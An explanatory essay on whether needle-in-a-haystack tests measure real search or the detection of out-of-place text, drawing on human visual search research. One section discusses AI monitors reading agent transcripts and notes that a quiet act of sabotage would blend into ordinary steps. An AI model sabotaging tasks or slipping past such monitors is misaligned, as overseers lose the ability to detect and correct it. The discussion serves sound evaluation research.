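# Do long-context retrieval tests measure search, or the detection of text that stands out?

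## How needle tests work and what is in dispute

A needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, measures whether a language model can retrieve one fact from a long text. The tester adds a sentence (the needle) to a long document on an unrelated subject (the haystack), then asks the model a question that only the needle answers. A model gets a perfect score if it answers correctly at every document length and needle position. Many models now come close, and researchers disagree about what that proves.

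### Tokens and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Windows have grown quickly. Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, tested nine models with windows ranging from 4,096 tokens to the 128,000 of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's profile of Anthropic's current public model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, lists the same window size.

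Inside the model, information travels from one token to another by attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made this mechanism the basis of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and the value carries the content that a match passes on. When the model works on the current token (say, the last token of the question), it multiplies that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each token $i$ so far. The product, scaled down by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, is the token's score:

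$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax formula then turns the scores into shares:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Every share is positive, and the shares sum to one. The model adds up the values of all the tokens, each weighted by its share, and passes the result to the next stage. The attention mass of a stretch of text is the sum of its tokens' shares.

The sum under the fraction line makes the attention shares add up to 1, so each added token reduces the share left for the others. Suppose one needle token scores 10 and every other token scores 0. Among 1,000 other tokens, the needle's share is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+1000)$, or about 96%. Among 100,000 it is 18%, and among a million it is 2%. To keep its 96% share while the haystack grows a hundredfold, the needle's score has to rise by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. These numbers are invented, and a real model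 runs many such calculations side by side (the original transformer had eight in each attention layer), so no single share decides an answer. Still, the arithmetic shows why adding even irrelevant text can hurt retrieval, and why retrieval depends so much on the gap between the needle's score and the other tokens' scores.

Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023), in *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The shares sum to one, so only a limited number of tokens can have a large share, however long the text is. A model that fetches only those tokens should therefore lose very little.

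### The passkey test

Mohtashami and Jaggi applied this idea by cutting the input into blocks of 50 tokens and training a model to fetch only the relevant blocks. They then created the passkey test to show that such a model could retrieve information from far back in its input.

The prompt begins with a notice that important information is hidden in irrelevant text and that a quiz will follow. The filler text is five short sentences, repeated, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue." At a random position, three short sentences interrupt the filler to give a pass key (a random number between 1 and 50,000), instruct the model to remember it, and repeat it. The prompt ends with the question of what the pass key is, followed by the first words of the reply, which the model has to complete. Mohtashami and Jaggi counted an answer as correct if the first whole number in the next 100 tokens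 was the key, and they averaged the results over 50 random keys.

The ordinary version of LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, found the key in prompts up to slightly more than 2,048 tokens, its training length, and failed completely beyond that. The version with block retrieval kept a high accuracy at 32,000 tokens. The test was adequate for checking whether distant text can affect the answer at all. It was also about as easy as such a check can be, since the key is the only number in the prompt and the question repeats the words of the sentence that contains it.

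### Kamradt's version, step by step

The test took its usual form in November 2023, when the developer Greg Kamradt published the program *Needle In A Haystack* (2023) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Later researchers have changed details of the procedure but kept its basic structure.

The tester first builds the haystack. Kamradt used essays by Paul Graham, a programmer and investor who writes mostly about start-ups, instead of repeated filler. The program joins the essays and cuts them to the length being tested, minus a small allowance (200 tokens by default) for instructions and the answer.

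The program then inserts the needle, a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. It places the needle at a set depth, where 0% is the start of the document and 100% is the end. Machlab and Battle repeated the procedure with the same essays, but moved each insertion to a sentence break so that the needle would not split another sentence.

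The tester then asks the question, whose wording has varied across tests. Machlab and Battle asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, using the needle's wording. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reran the experiment with code based on Kamradt's and asked for the "most fun" thing instead. Both prompts also included an instruction to rely only on the text provided.

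Scoring the answer takes some judgement because a model can phrase it in many ways. Kamradt had GPT-4 mark the answers for one of his runs. Machlab and Battle had GPT-4 Turbo mark 31,275 answers on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the needle) to 5 (completely accurate). *NeedleBench*, a later family of tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses keywords instead of a judge. An answer gets 100 if it contains any one of a few keywords and 0 if it contains none. The scoring method affects what a percentage means. A model that missed every needle would score 20% on Machlab and Battle's scale but zero under keyword marking.

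The tester repeats this for many combinations of length and depth and plots the scores as a coloured grid, with length along one side and depth along the other. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show his first two grids. For GPT-4 he used 15 lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and 15 depths. Retrieval began to fail in the longest documents when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1 he used 35 lengths up to 200,000 tokens and 35 depths, and accuracy fell as the documents grew. He tested each GPT-4 combination only once, or twice at the larger lengths, so the grid's broad regions are more trustworthy than any single cell.

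A grid also describes one needle and one question. Machlab and Battle kept the essays and changed only those two sentences. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% when the needle was about a patent held by an invented company, and 93.7% when it was the sandwich sentence moved to an invented town. With the original San Francisco needle it scored 68.2%. If every failure got the lowest mark, that last figure means that about 40% of the answers were wrong. Many of these answers were sensible tourist advice, with the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz among the suggestions, and Machlab and Battle conclude that the model fell back on what it had learned in training. It may have missed the needle, or it may have registered the needle and preferred its own knowledge. The score cannot distinguish the two. (Li and colleagues avoid the problem with made-up facts, such as a legendary shard on an invented island.)

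### What developers report

It soon became standard to present a nearly flawless grid of needle-test results for a model with a long context window. Google included a needle test in its technical report on Gemini 1.5. The needle test in *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) borrows from Google's but otherwise follows the passkey format. Li and colleagues note that many models score close to perfect, but warn that such scores do not guarantee comprehension when the relevant material is spread throughout the text.

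Results from Yuan and colleagues suggest that needle scores are only loosely tied to performance on other long-text tasks. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 100 on their needle test and averaged 45.2 on LongBench, a collection of tasks that includes answering questions about documents, summarising them and completing code. That gap proves little by itself, because the tasks are marked differently and a summary isn't expected to score 100. The experiments with reduced memory are more informative. A model normally stores the keys and values of every token it has read, and Yuan and colleagues tested methods that shrink this store. H2O cut it to an eighth, and the needle score stayed at 100 while the LongBench average slipped to 43.4. InfLLM only halved the store, but the needle score fell to 22.7 while the average was still 42.5. A method can therefore severely impair needle retrieval while preserving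 most other performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the needle score is a general measure of long-context ability.

At least some of the newest announcements no longer include the single-needle grid. The long-context table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains only a harder related test, in which the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight similar requests planted in a long conversation. Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows new models closely, wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished one of the ongoing challenges". For Anthropic's Mythos 5, the third-party guide Agentpedia cites scores on GraphWalks, in which the model has to follow links through a network written out in its input. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out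 of 100 on a 256,000-token version and 79.4 at a million tokens. The November 2026 announcements, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), have no section on long context. Developers have moved on to harder tests, but they still present retrieval from a long input as evidence that a model can handle one.

### Monitors, transcripts and the dispute

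Some of the longest texts that models now read are records of what other models did. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. Its transcript records its messages, its tool calls and their results. A monitor is a model that reads another model's transcript and flags or scores harmful conduct. OpenAI runs a system of classifiers over the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models, and the system automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour drew the more serious flags about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Published indications of transcript length are rough. At the upper end, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens in long-running tasks", and OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep notes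 when a coding session outgrows the context window. A monitor with a million-token window could not read a transcript of several million tokens all at once.

Whether a high needle score is a reason to trust a monitor with that job depends on how models achieve it. They may find the needle because it differs from the text around it. A remark about sandwiches in a park resembles nothing in an essay about start-ups, and Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, a guide by a company that sells evaluation tools, calls it an "out of place statement". A model might pick out such a sentence without being given the question. Models may also find the needle by matching its wording to the question's. Machlab and Battle say they worded their questions to allow "near-trivial extraction", and their San Francisco question repeats nearly half of the needle word for word. A third possibility, suggested by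 the test's name, is that models can find a passage that looks like its neighbours and shares little wording with the question. Psychologists make a similar distinction in human vision, between objects that people notice at a glance and objects that they have to search for.

All three explanations are compatible with a perfect grid on Kamradt's test. They imply different results for a model that monitors an agent for sabotage, because a quiet act of sabotage looks much like the hundreds of ordinary steps around it, and whoever writes the monitor's instructions does not know beforehand what words that step will contain.

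## Pop-out and conjunction search in human vision

People can find a red letter among green ones at once, whether there are five green letters or fifty. Finding a red O among green Os and red Ns takes longer, and each added letter slows the search further. Psychologists began measuring this difference in the 1960s and 1970s. They still disagree about its cause, but they have learned a good deal about when a search is easy.

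### The basic experiment

In a visual search experiment, a participant looks for one item, the target, among other items, the distractors. Usually half of the displays contain a target. The participant presses one key for "present" and another for "absent", and the experimenter varies the number of items. For many tasks, a plot of response time against the number of items is nearly a straight line. The slope of this line, called the search slope, is the extra time per added item. The intercept is the time taken by everything else, such as pressing the key.

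When a target pops out, the line is nearly flat. A rising line is what one would expect from a person who checks the items one at a time. Suppose each check takes $t$ milliseconds and the person stops on finding the target. In a display of $n$ items without a target, the person has to check all $n$. With a target, the search is as likely to end on the first check as on the last, so the average number of checks is $(n+1)/2$. If $a$ is the time for everything else, the average response times are

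$$RT_{\text{absent}} = a + tn \qquad\qquad RT_{\text{present}} = a + t\,\frac{n+1}{2}$$

In serial search, attention goes from item to item and stops at the target. If each item takes time $t$, response time rises by $t$ per item when there is no target and by an average of $t/2$ when there is one. Researchers long treated this two-to-one ratio as the mark of serial search, as opposed to parallel search, in which people process all items at the same time.

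### Feature integration theory

The best-known explanation of the slopes comes from *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980). Each display was a card with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, and the distractors were brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition, six participants looked for a green T. This is a conjunction search because the target shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the Ts, so only the combination distinguishes it. In the other condition, the distractors were the same but the target was either a blue letter or an S, so a single feature distinguished it.

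A further experiment compared an easy conjunction search with a hard one, in which the two colours were very similar. The slopes from both experiments, in milliseconds per item, were:

| Target and distractors | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S, among brown Ts and green Xs | 3.1 | 25.1 |
| Green T, among brown Ts and green Xs | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Red O, among green Os and red Ns | 20.5 | 39.5 |
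| Green T, among green Xs and blue Ts in a similar ink | 55.1 | 92.4 |

According to the fitted lines, increasing the number of letters from 1 to 30 raised the time to find a green T from about 430 to 1,260 milliseconds, but the time to find a blue letter or an S rose only from about 450 to 540. A green T alone on its card took no longer to recognise than a lone S or blue letter, so the difficulty comes from the other letters on the card. In all three conjunction searches, the slope with a target was roughly half the slope without one, as it should be if people check items one at a time. Treisman and Gelade estimated that each check took about 60 milliseconds in the first green T search.

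Their theory explains the pattern with two stages. The visual system registers simple features, such as colour, orientation and direction of movement, automatically and in parallel across the whole field of view. It registers each kind separately, so at this stage it has a record of green and of T shapes, but not of which green thing is a T. Joining features into an object takes focused attention, which can deal with only one place at a time. People therefore need to attend to each item to find a green T, but not to notice a blue letter. The theory also predicts that when attention is overloaded, people will sometimes join features wrongly and see an object that isn't there. Treisman had already found such errors with schematic faces, on about 20% of the trials in which people answered too quickly.

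Treisman and Gelade called their own hypothesis extreme and tried several ways of breaking it. They kept two participants at the green T for 1,664 trials to see whether practice would turn it into a pop-out target. The slopes fell for about seven blocks of trials and then levelled off, and the lines stayed straight. The easy and hard conjunction searches addressed the idea that people go item by item only when a task is difficult. The easy version was nearly three times as fast as the hard one but kept the same two-to-one pattern. (The hard slopes come from four people, because two others missed too many targets. Even those four missed about a fifth of the targets in the largest displays.)

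Finally, Treisman and Gelade tested whether similarity alone could make the green T hard to find, since it shares a feature with every distractor, while a blue letter or an S shares one with only half of them. They reproduced these relations with black ellipses that differed only in size. The target was either a medium ellipse, between two sizes of distractor, or an ellipse larger or smaller than all the others. Searches were slow, some taking three seconds, but the times for the medium target levelled off as the display grew instead of rising linearly. Treisman and Gelade concluded that an intermediate position among the distractors could not explain the conjunction result. However, a search for a single feature had been slower in their data than a search for a combination, which counts against equating single features with easy search.

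### Similarity and variety

Duncan and Humphreys (1989), in *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, rejected Treisman's distinctions between serial and parallel search and between features and conjunctions. They argued that search difficulty varies continuously, increasing as distractors become more similar to the target and less similar to each other.

They proposed that the visual system first groups and describes everything on display in parallel, and that items then compete for access to awareness. An item gains more weight the better it matches a description of what the person is looking for, so distractors that resemble the target compete strongly. Items that form a group gain and lose weight together. If all the distractors are alike, suppressing one helps to suppress the rest, and the person can dismiss the background as a whole, which isn't possible when the distractors are mixed.

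People search for the letter L among Ts more efficiently when all the distractors have the same orientation than when they are rotated at random. Both letters consist of the same two strokes, arranged differently, so Treisman's feature integration theory predicts that people need to attend to each letter. The Open University's *Non-target effects*, a page from a psychology course, says the effect of orientation does not fit well with the basic version of the theory.

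Similarity theory can also account for Treisman and Gelade's first experiment without a special step for joining features. The search for the green T met both conditions for a hard search, because the target resembled every distractor in one respect and the distractors were of two quite different kinds. The blue letter appeared among the same mixed distractors, but its colour matched none of them.

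However, variety matters more in some tasks than in others. *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search* reports experiments that changed how readily the distractors separate into groups. The change made almost no difference when people searched for a combination of colour and orientation, or of length and orientation, but it clearly affected a task in which they had to tell textures apart.

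### Guided Search

During the 1980s, several laboratories found conjunction searches that were much faster than item-by-item checking would allow. Wolfe (2021), in *Guided Search 6.0*, explains why with a simple case. People looking for a 2 among 5s, drawn in the angular digits of an old calculator, need about 43 milliseconds per displayed item when the 2 is there and 95 when it isn't. If they know that the 2 is purple and that half the digits are purple, they can ignore the other half, which halves the time per displayed item. They still have to search the purple digits, because colour alone doesn't identify the 2.

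Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues made this the basis of a model called Guided Search in 1989. In the model, the early, parallel stage of vision directs attention to the most likely item first. In pop-out, this guidance is perfect, so attention always goes to the target first. In a search for a 2 among 5s of the same colour, there is no guidance. Conjunction searches fall between these two cases. Treisman revised her theory in the same period, but according to Wolfe, critics kept attacking positions she had given up.

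The central component of the model is the priority map, a running estimate of how much each place in view deserves attention. The version from 1994 combined two sources. One is salience, which depends on how far an item differs from its surroundings, whatever the person is looking for. The other is knowledge of the target's features. A minimal formula for the priority of a location $x$ is

$$P(x) = w_S\,S(x) + w_K\,K(x)$$

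where $S$ is the salience of the item there, $K$ is its match with the features the person has in mind, and the two $w$s are weights. Attention goes to the location with the highest value. If the item there turns out to be a distractor, attention moves on to the next peak. *Terms of debate*, a set of definitions that researchers in the field have agreed on, keeps the two ideas apart in the same way: *Terms of debate* reserves "salience map" for a map that depends on the display alone and uses "priority map" once goals or past experience also count.

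The sixth version, from 2021, adds three sources of guidance. People look more readily at features they have recently found, at features that have earned them a reward, and at places where the scene makes the target likely, such as near the sink when they want a toothbrush. Wolfe considers the scene by far the most important of the three.

A salient item can attract attention even when the searcher knows it isn't the target, as a few blue squares do in a search for orange ones. The effect is strong at first but fades quickly, which may be why people don't get stuck on the most striking part of a picture.

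The information that guides attention is also coarser than what people perceive once they attend to an item. People can see that a line leans half a degree from vertical, but the lean has to be roughly 10 to 15 degrees before it directs attention. Guidance also depends on categories such as "steep". A line tilted 10 degrees to the left is easy to find among lines tilted 50 degrees to either side, because it is the only steep one. Rotating the whole set by 20 degrees preserves the angles between the lines, but the target becomes the steepest of several steep lines and is harder to find. So similarity in Duncan and Humphreys's sense does matter, but it can't be determined from the angles between the lines alone.

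There is also some evidence from the brain. *Guided visual search is associated with target boosting and distractor suppression* describes an experiment in which people looked for a T among Ls, in a mixture of cyan and yellow letters. In blocks where they knew the T's colour beforehand, activity in the early visual areas changed in line with a priority map about 200 milliseconds into the search. The delay suggests that the signal came from elsewhere in the brain, but the map's location remains unknown.

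### Search asymmetry

A circle crossed by a short line is easy to find among plain circles, but the time needed to find a plain circle among crossed ones rises steadily with the number of items. Psychologists call this a search asymmetry. A symmetrical measure of similarity gives the same value for the two shapes in both searches, so it cannot explain why one search is so much harder.

Treisman proposed that the visual system signals the presence of a feature but not its absence. A crossed circle among plain ones is the only item that produces a response to a line. When the target is a plain circle among crossed ones, it produces no response that the others don't also produce. The only clue to it is a slightly weaker total response to lines, so people have to look from item to item for the one without a line. In *Feature Analysis in Early Vision* (1988), Treisman and Gormican reviewed the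 evidence and used such asymmetries to work out which properties vision treats as basic features. A property is a good candidate if adding it to the target makes the target pop out and removing it makes the search slow.

### Looking for the odd one out, or for a known feature

Participants in most of these experiments are told what the target looks like, but they don't necessarily use that information. If the target is the only unusual item on display, they can find it by looking for whatever is odd.

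This possibility became important in a dispute about distraction. In the early 1990s Jan Theeuwes asked people to look for a circle among diamonds. Each shape contained a line, and participants reported the orientation of the one inside the circle. On some trials one of the diamonds had a different colour from everything else. People responded more slowly on those trials, even though colour was irrelevant to the task. Theeuwes concluded that a salient item captures attention whatever the person intends.

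William Bacon and Howard Egeth pointed out in 1994 that the circle was the only shape that wasn't a diamond. Participants told to find the circle may therefore have taken the easier approach of looking for whichever item differed from the rest. Bacon and Egeth called this singleton detection, a singleton being an item that is unique in some respect. A diamond in a unique colour is also a singleton, so it would distract people using this approach. They called the alternative feature search, in which people look for the circular shape itself and an odd colour should not distract them.

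Bacon and Egeth first repeated the original task and found the same delay. They then changed the task so that people could not rely on looking for the odd shape. In their second experiment, some displays held more than one circle, all of them targets, so the target was no longer unique. In their third, some displays included a square and a triangle as well as the diamonds, which made the circle one of several odd shapes. People were still told to find the circle. In both experiments, the oddly coloured shape no longer slowed them down.

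The third experiment mixed its new displays with the old kind, in which the circle was the only odd shape. The delay disappeared on the old displays too. People had the same type of display and the same instruction as in the first experiment, and gave the same correct answers, but they were evidently finding the circle in a different way. The difference was that looking for an odd shape was no longer a reliable way to find the circle across the block of trials.

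Theeuwes offered another explanation in 2004. A display of mixed shapes is harder to search, so people may concentrate on a small area at a time, and an odd colour outside that area cannot distract them. The result on the old displays is evidence against a simple version of this, because those displays were no harder to search than before, but people could still have kept a narrow focus throughout the block. Later experiments by Egeth and Dominique Lamy replicated the 1994 finding but also found that an item that suddenly appears can capture attention even when people are looking for a specific feature.

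Kamradt's needle test has the same ambiguity as Theeuwes's original task, since the sandwich sentence is both what the question asks for and the odd one out. Bacon and Egeth's experiments suggest two remedies. A tester can surround the needle with other odd sentences, so that oddness no longer picks it out, or add a single irrelevant odd sentence and see whether it interferes. One difference makes the second remedy harder to apply. Bacon and Egeth's participants usually gave the right answer in every condition, and the interference appeared in their response times. A needle test scores only the answer, so interference too weak to cause an error would leave no trace in the grid. (How far language models resemble people in such tasks is a separate question, which later experiments address directly.)

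### What a slope can prove

Search time that rises in a straight line with the number of items, and twice as steeply when the target is absent, can occur without serial search, even though the case for serial search rests on these two patterns. The Psychonomic Society's *Popout and the Airbus A380*, an article for general readers, explains the basic idea that if people process all items at once but have limited resources to divide among them, each item gets less as the display grows, and the search slows down.

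Average response times cannot always show whether a person searches items all at once or one at a time. Suppose a person processes every item at the same time, with enough total capacity to finish one item every 60 milliseconds on average. When an item is finished, its share of capacity goes to those that remain. If finishing times are exponentially distributed and the items share capacity equally, the person finishes an item every 60 milliseconds on average, however many remain, and the target is equally likely to be finished first, last or anywhere in between. The average response times are then exactly those of a person who checks one item at a time for 60 milliseconds each.

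*Stimulus discriminability in visual search* reports results that also conflict with the limited-capacity model. At 80% accuracy, the trade-off among the number of items, the duration of the display and the difference between target and distractors departed significantly from the model's predictions for colour, orientation and the fineness of a pattern. A third option is parallel processing with no limit on capacity, in which larger displays are harder only because they contain more distractors that could be mistaken for the target.

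In the 1990s, Wolfe pooled 2,500 experimental sessions from ten years of work in his laboratory, about a million trials. The slopes formed a single cluster, not the two that would be expected from two kinds of search, one near zero and one higher. The median slope with a target present was 8.4 milliseconds per item, close to the 10 milliseconds that many researchers used as the border between parallel and serial search. Types of task differed on average, but their ranges overlapped, so a slope alone could not identify the task it came from. The data also did not fit the two-to-one ratio well. In tasks such as finding a T among Ls, which many regarded as the purest case of serial search, the ratio averaged about 2.8.

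Some psychologists, including Árni Kristjánsson (2015), have gone further and argued that slopes are too ambiguous to be of much use. Kristjánsson had people do the same searches with two ways of responding, either pressing a different key for each answer or pressing a single key for only one of the answers, and the slopes differed. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, replied that errors explain much of this difference. In the single-key version, errors rose more steeply with the number of items, so people were sacrificing accuracy for speed on the large displays, which flattens the slope.

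Wolfe's more general defence is a thought experiment in which people look for the name of a capital city in a list of words. They have to read the words one after another, so each added word adds a fixed amount of time to the search. Spelling the words backwards makes each one slower to read, and the slope rises. If people know that the capital is in black and half the words are in red, the slope halves. If only one word is black, the slope is zero, because people find it by its colour and read only that word, not because they can read the whole list at once. Asking whether the city lies east or west of Zurich adds the same amount of time to every search but doesn't change the slope, since people have to work it out only for the word they find.

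The slope therefore depends on both how well something guides attention to the target and how long each item takes to inspect, and a good experiment can separate the two. The single black word also matters for needle tests, because a reader can find the target equally fast in a list of any length while reading almost none of the list.

*Parallel and serial processes in visual search* (2007) sought better evidence than average search times by using displays with several targets, for which serial and parallel models make different predictions. Most of the searches fitted a parallel process with limited capacity, including many previously thought to be serial, but a smaller group did appear to be truly serial. Wolfe now thinks search can't be cleanly classified as one or the other. Attention seems to select a new item about 20 times a second, but recognising an object takes at least 150 milliseconds,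 so attention must select new items before earlier ones have been recognised. He compares this to a car wash, where cars enter one by one but several are being washed at any moment.

### A continuum of efficiency

The original version of feature integration theory has not held up, because conjunctions can be easy to find and single features can be hard. Its description of the early, parallel registration of features has held up better, and Guided Search is built on it. There is little disagreement left about the search slopes. *Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search* (Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, 2010) places them on a continuum from near zero to more than 25 or 30 milliseconds per item. *Visual Search*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, likewise places guided searches between efficient and inefficient ones. Even in pop-out searches, careful measurements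 show that response times rise slightly with each doubling of the number of items.

Where a search falls on the continuum depends on how much the target resembles the distractors, how varied the distractors are, and how well the searcher can use their knowledge to pick out the target before inspecting anything closely. *What Makes Joint Visual Search Efficient?*, a recent paper on pairs of people who search together, treats the slope as a measure of how strongly the target outranks the distractors on the priority map, without concluding whether the search is serial.

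According to Wolfe, people who know exactly which everyday object they are looking for get almost no guidance when searching a varied set of objects, even if the target is distinctive. Their search slopes resemble those for finding a 2 among 5s. People looking for any animal do somewhat better. They pass over coins and flags, which are rounder or squarer than any animal, but stop to check crumpled clothes.

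## Three different reasons a needle can be easy to find

Three facts could explain why models find Kamradt's sandwich sentence. It is out of place among essays on start-ups, it repeats many of the question's words, and nothing else in the essays answers the question. The first is salience, which depends on the needle and the haystack. The second is question match, which depends on the needle and the question. The third is competition, which depends mainly on the question and the rest of the haystack.

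The three properties are therefore hard to change separately. Swapping the haystack may change both salience and competition, and rewriting the needle may change both salience and question match. Rewriting the question doesn't change salience, but it can change competition and question match.

### Salience

Salience is how far the needle differs from the text around it, whatever the question. One way to measure it uses the predictions of a language model, which gives every possible next token a probability. For a sentence $s$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that follows a stretch of haystack $h$, the surprisal is

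$$I(s \mid h) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(w_i \mid h, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The unit is the bit, and each halving of a token's probability adds one bit. Suppose a sentence about pizza has ten tokens, and a model reading a restaurant guide gives each of them a probability of 1/8. Each token contributes 3 bits, so the surprisal is 30 bits. If the same tokens have a probability of only 1/64 each in an essay about start-ups, the surprisal is 60 bits. (The numbers are invented, and real probabilities vary a lot from token to token.)

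High surprisal does not always mean that a sentence is odd, because some ordinary things are improbable wherever they occur. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, give the example of a deal in bridge. Every deal is astronomically improbable, and no deal is strange. Their alternative measure adds up how much more probable the other outcomes were than the one that occurred:

$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i)$$

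A token with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. If the model gives the remaining 999/1,000 to a single other token, the first token's oddballness is 0.999 − 0.001, or 0.998. If the model gives 1,000 tokens equal probability, the oddballness is zero, although the surprisal is still about 10 bits. Graliński and colleagues used oddballness and raw probability to find grammatical errors, and oddballness did slightly better with every model they tried.

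A tester can also compare a whole sentence's surprisal with and without the haystack. The earlier text helps the model predict a sentence that belongs there, but it doesn't help with a sentence on another subject and may even mislead the model. *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* describes an early use of this idea to find where one document ends and the next begins. It compares a model that draws on many previous sentences with one that sees only the last few words. If the first model's predictions suddenly get worse relative to the second's, a new document may have begun.

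The other common measure is embedding distance. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, used embeddings to score how well a needle blends in. Chroma divided the haystack into chunks and averaged the needle's similarity to the five most similar chunks, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In a haystack of Paul Graham's essays, needles about writing advice averaged 0.529 and needles about searching research papers averaged 0.368, so the second set is more salient there. Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, though, so a needle that contradicts the sentence before it can still get a high similarity score.

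### Question match

Question match is how closely the needle resembles the question, in wording or in meaning. It doesn't depend on the haystack. Chroma measured it with the same kind of similarity score, and its eight needles for one question about the essays scored from 0.445 to 0.775. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) reports results for the extreme case, an "easy mode" in which the needle includes both the question and its answer.

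A question can be clearly related to the needle in meaning without sharing its wording. For example, "How should a visitor to northern California spend a free afternoon?" has almost no words in common with the sandwich sentence. A model that answers this question has done more than match words, but the needle stands out as much as before, and nothing else in the text is a plausible answer.

### Absence of competitors

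A competitor, which Chroma and many others call a distractor, is text in the haystack that resembles the needle or partly answers the question. One of Chroma's needles gives the best writing tip the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One of that needle's competitors gives the best tip from a college professor, which was to write every day.

How much a competing sentence interferes with retrieval depends less on whether it looks like the needle than on whether it could be mistaken for the answer. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence stating a secret code, such as the river's, among sentences with the same form. Codes for other things did little harm, while a second, different code for the river caused most of the errors.

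The softmax formula for attention suggests why a few competitors can matter more than a lot of filler. If one competitor gets the same score as the needle, the needle's share of attention can't exceed a half, and with four such competitors it can't exceed a fifth. Unrelated sentences usually score much lower, so it takes a very large number of them to reduce the needle's share as much. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) notes that the original needle tests used irrelevant documents that couldn't be confused with the needle.

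### Four hard cases

A sentence that recommends a pizzeria is salient among essays on start-ups, and it has no competitors. The tester controls how closely its wording matches the question, and can ask which pizzeria is best or where a hungry person should go tonight. A model that answers both questions correctly doesn't need shared wording, but the sentence's salience or its lack of competitors could still explain the model's success.

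Now suppose the needle is a line that gives a random four-digit code for the river, and the haystack is a thousand similar lines for other things. The needle's digits have a surprisal of about 13 bits, but so do the digits on every other line, so the needle doesn't stand out. A model can find it only because the question names the river. The same line would be extremely odd among the repeated sentences about grass and sky that Mohtashami and Jaggi used for their passkey test, although the surprisal of its digits would barely change.

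A needle can be a detail that was already in the text. In *The Great Gatsby*, Gatsby looks across the bay at a green light, and a tester could ask what colour it is. Fitzgerald wrote the detail for that place in the novel, so it does not stand out in the way a planted sentence does. But a model trained on the novel can answer without searching the text it is given. It may also predict the passage almost word for word, so the surprisal is very low even though a new reader might find the passage striking. Surprisal therefore depends on what the model already knows as well as on the text.

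The same problem affects a demonstration in Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023). Anthropic changed one line of the novel so that the narrator, Mr. Carraway, became a software engineer, and asked Claude Instant to "spot what was different". The model answered correctly in 22 seconds. It may have found the line because a software engineer is odd in a novel from 1925, or because it remembered the original text. Using an unpublished novel would have ruled out the second explanation.

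The last case is an odd sentence unrelated to the question, such as a remark about sandwiches when the question is about a start-up's funding. It is salient but useless, like the oddly coloured diamond in Theeuwes's experiments. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant sentences placed before a question drew attention inside the model and lowered the score of the right answer, whether they were about physics, another country's geography, or a different fact about the same country. The effect persisted even when the sentence's subject was close to the question's, so it may come from irrelevant text in general rather than from salience.

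### The argument that salience explains the scores

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, argue that a needle unrelated to its haystack gives models a "shortcut". Spelled out in full, the case against needle tests has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The needle differs from the haystack.
2. The difference is enough to locate the needle.
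3. Models use the difference to locate it.
4. The things people need to find in real documents don't differ from their surroundings in this way.
5. Therefore, a high needle score does not predict success in real searches.

In the usual tests, the needle plainly differs from the haystack. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the needle as a string distinguished by its "clear irrelevance to the rest of the passage". But Chroma identified a common theme in each haystack, wrote needles on that theme, and used a clustering program to check that they belonged to it. Standing out would not explain a high score on those needles, unless they differ from the haystack in a way that the program could not detect.

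The difference may not be enough to locate the needle. Suppose a haystack of 100,000 tokens contains 4,000 sentences, and 1% of them are at least as odd as the needle, because essayists digress, quote and tell jokes. A model that used only oddness would have 41 candidates, including the needle. It would pick the right one reliably only if the needle were the oddest sentence in the document, as a sentence about a sandwich may well be in a set of essays about start-ups. A tester could check by computing the oddness of every sentence.

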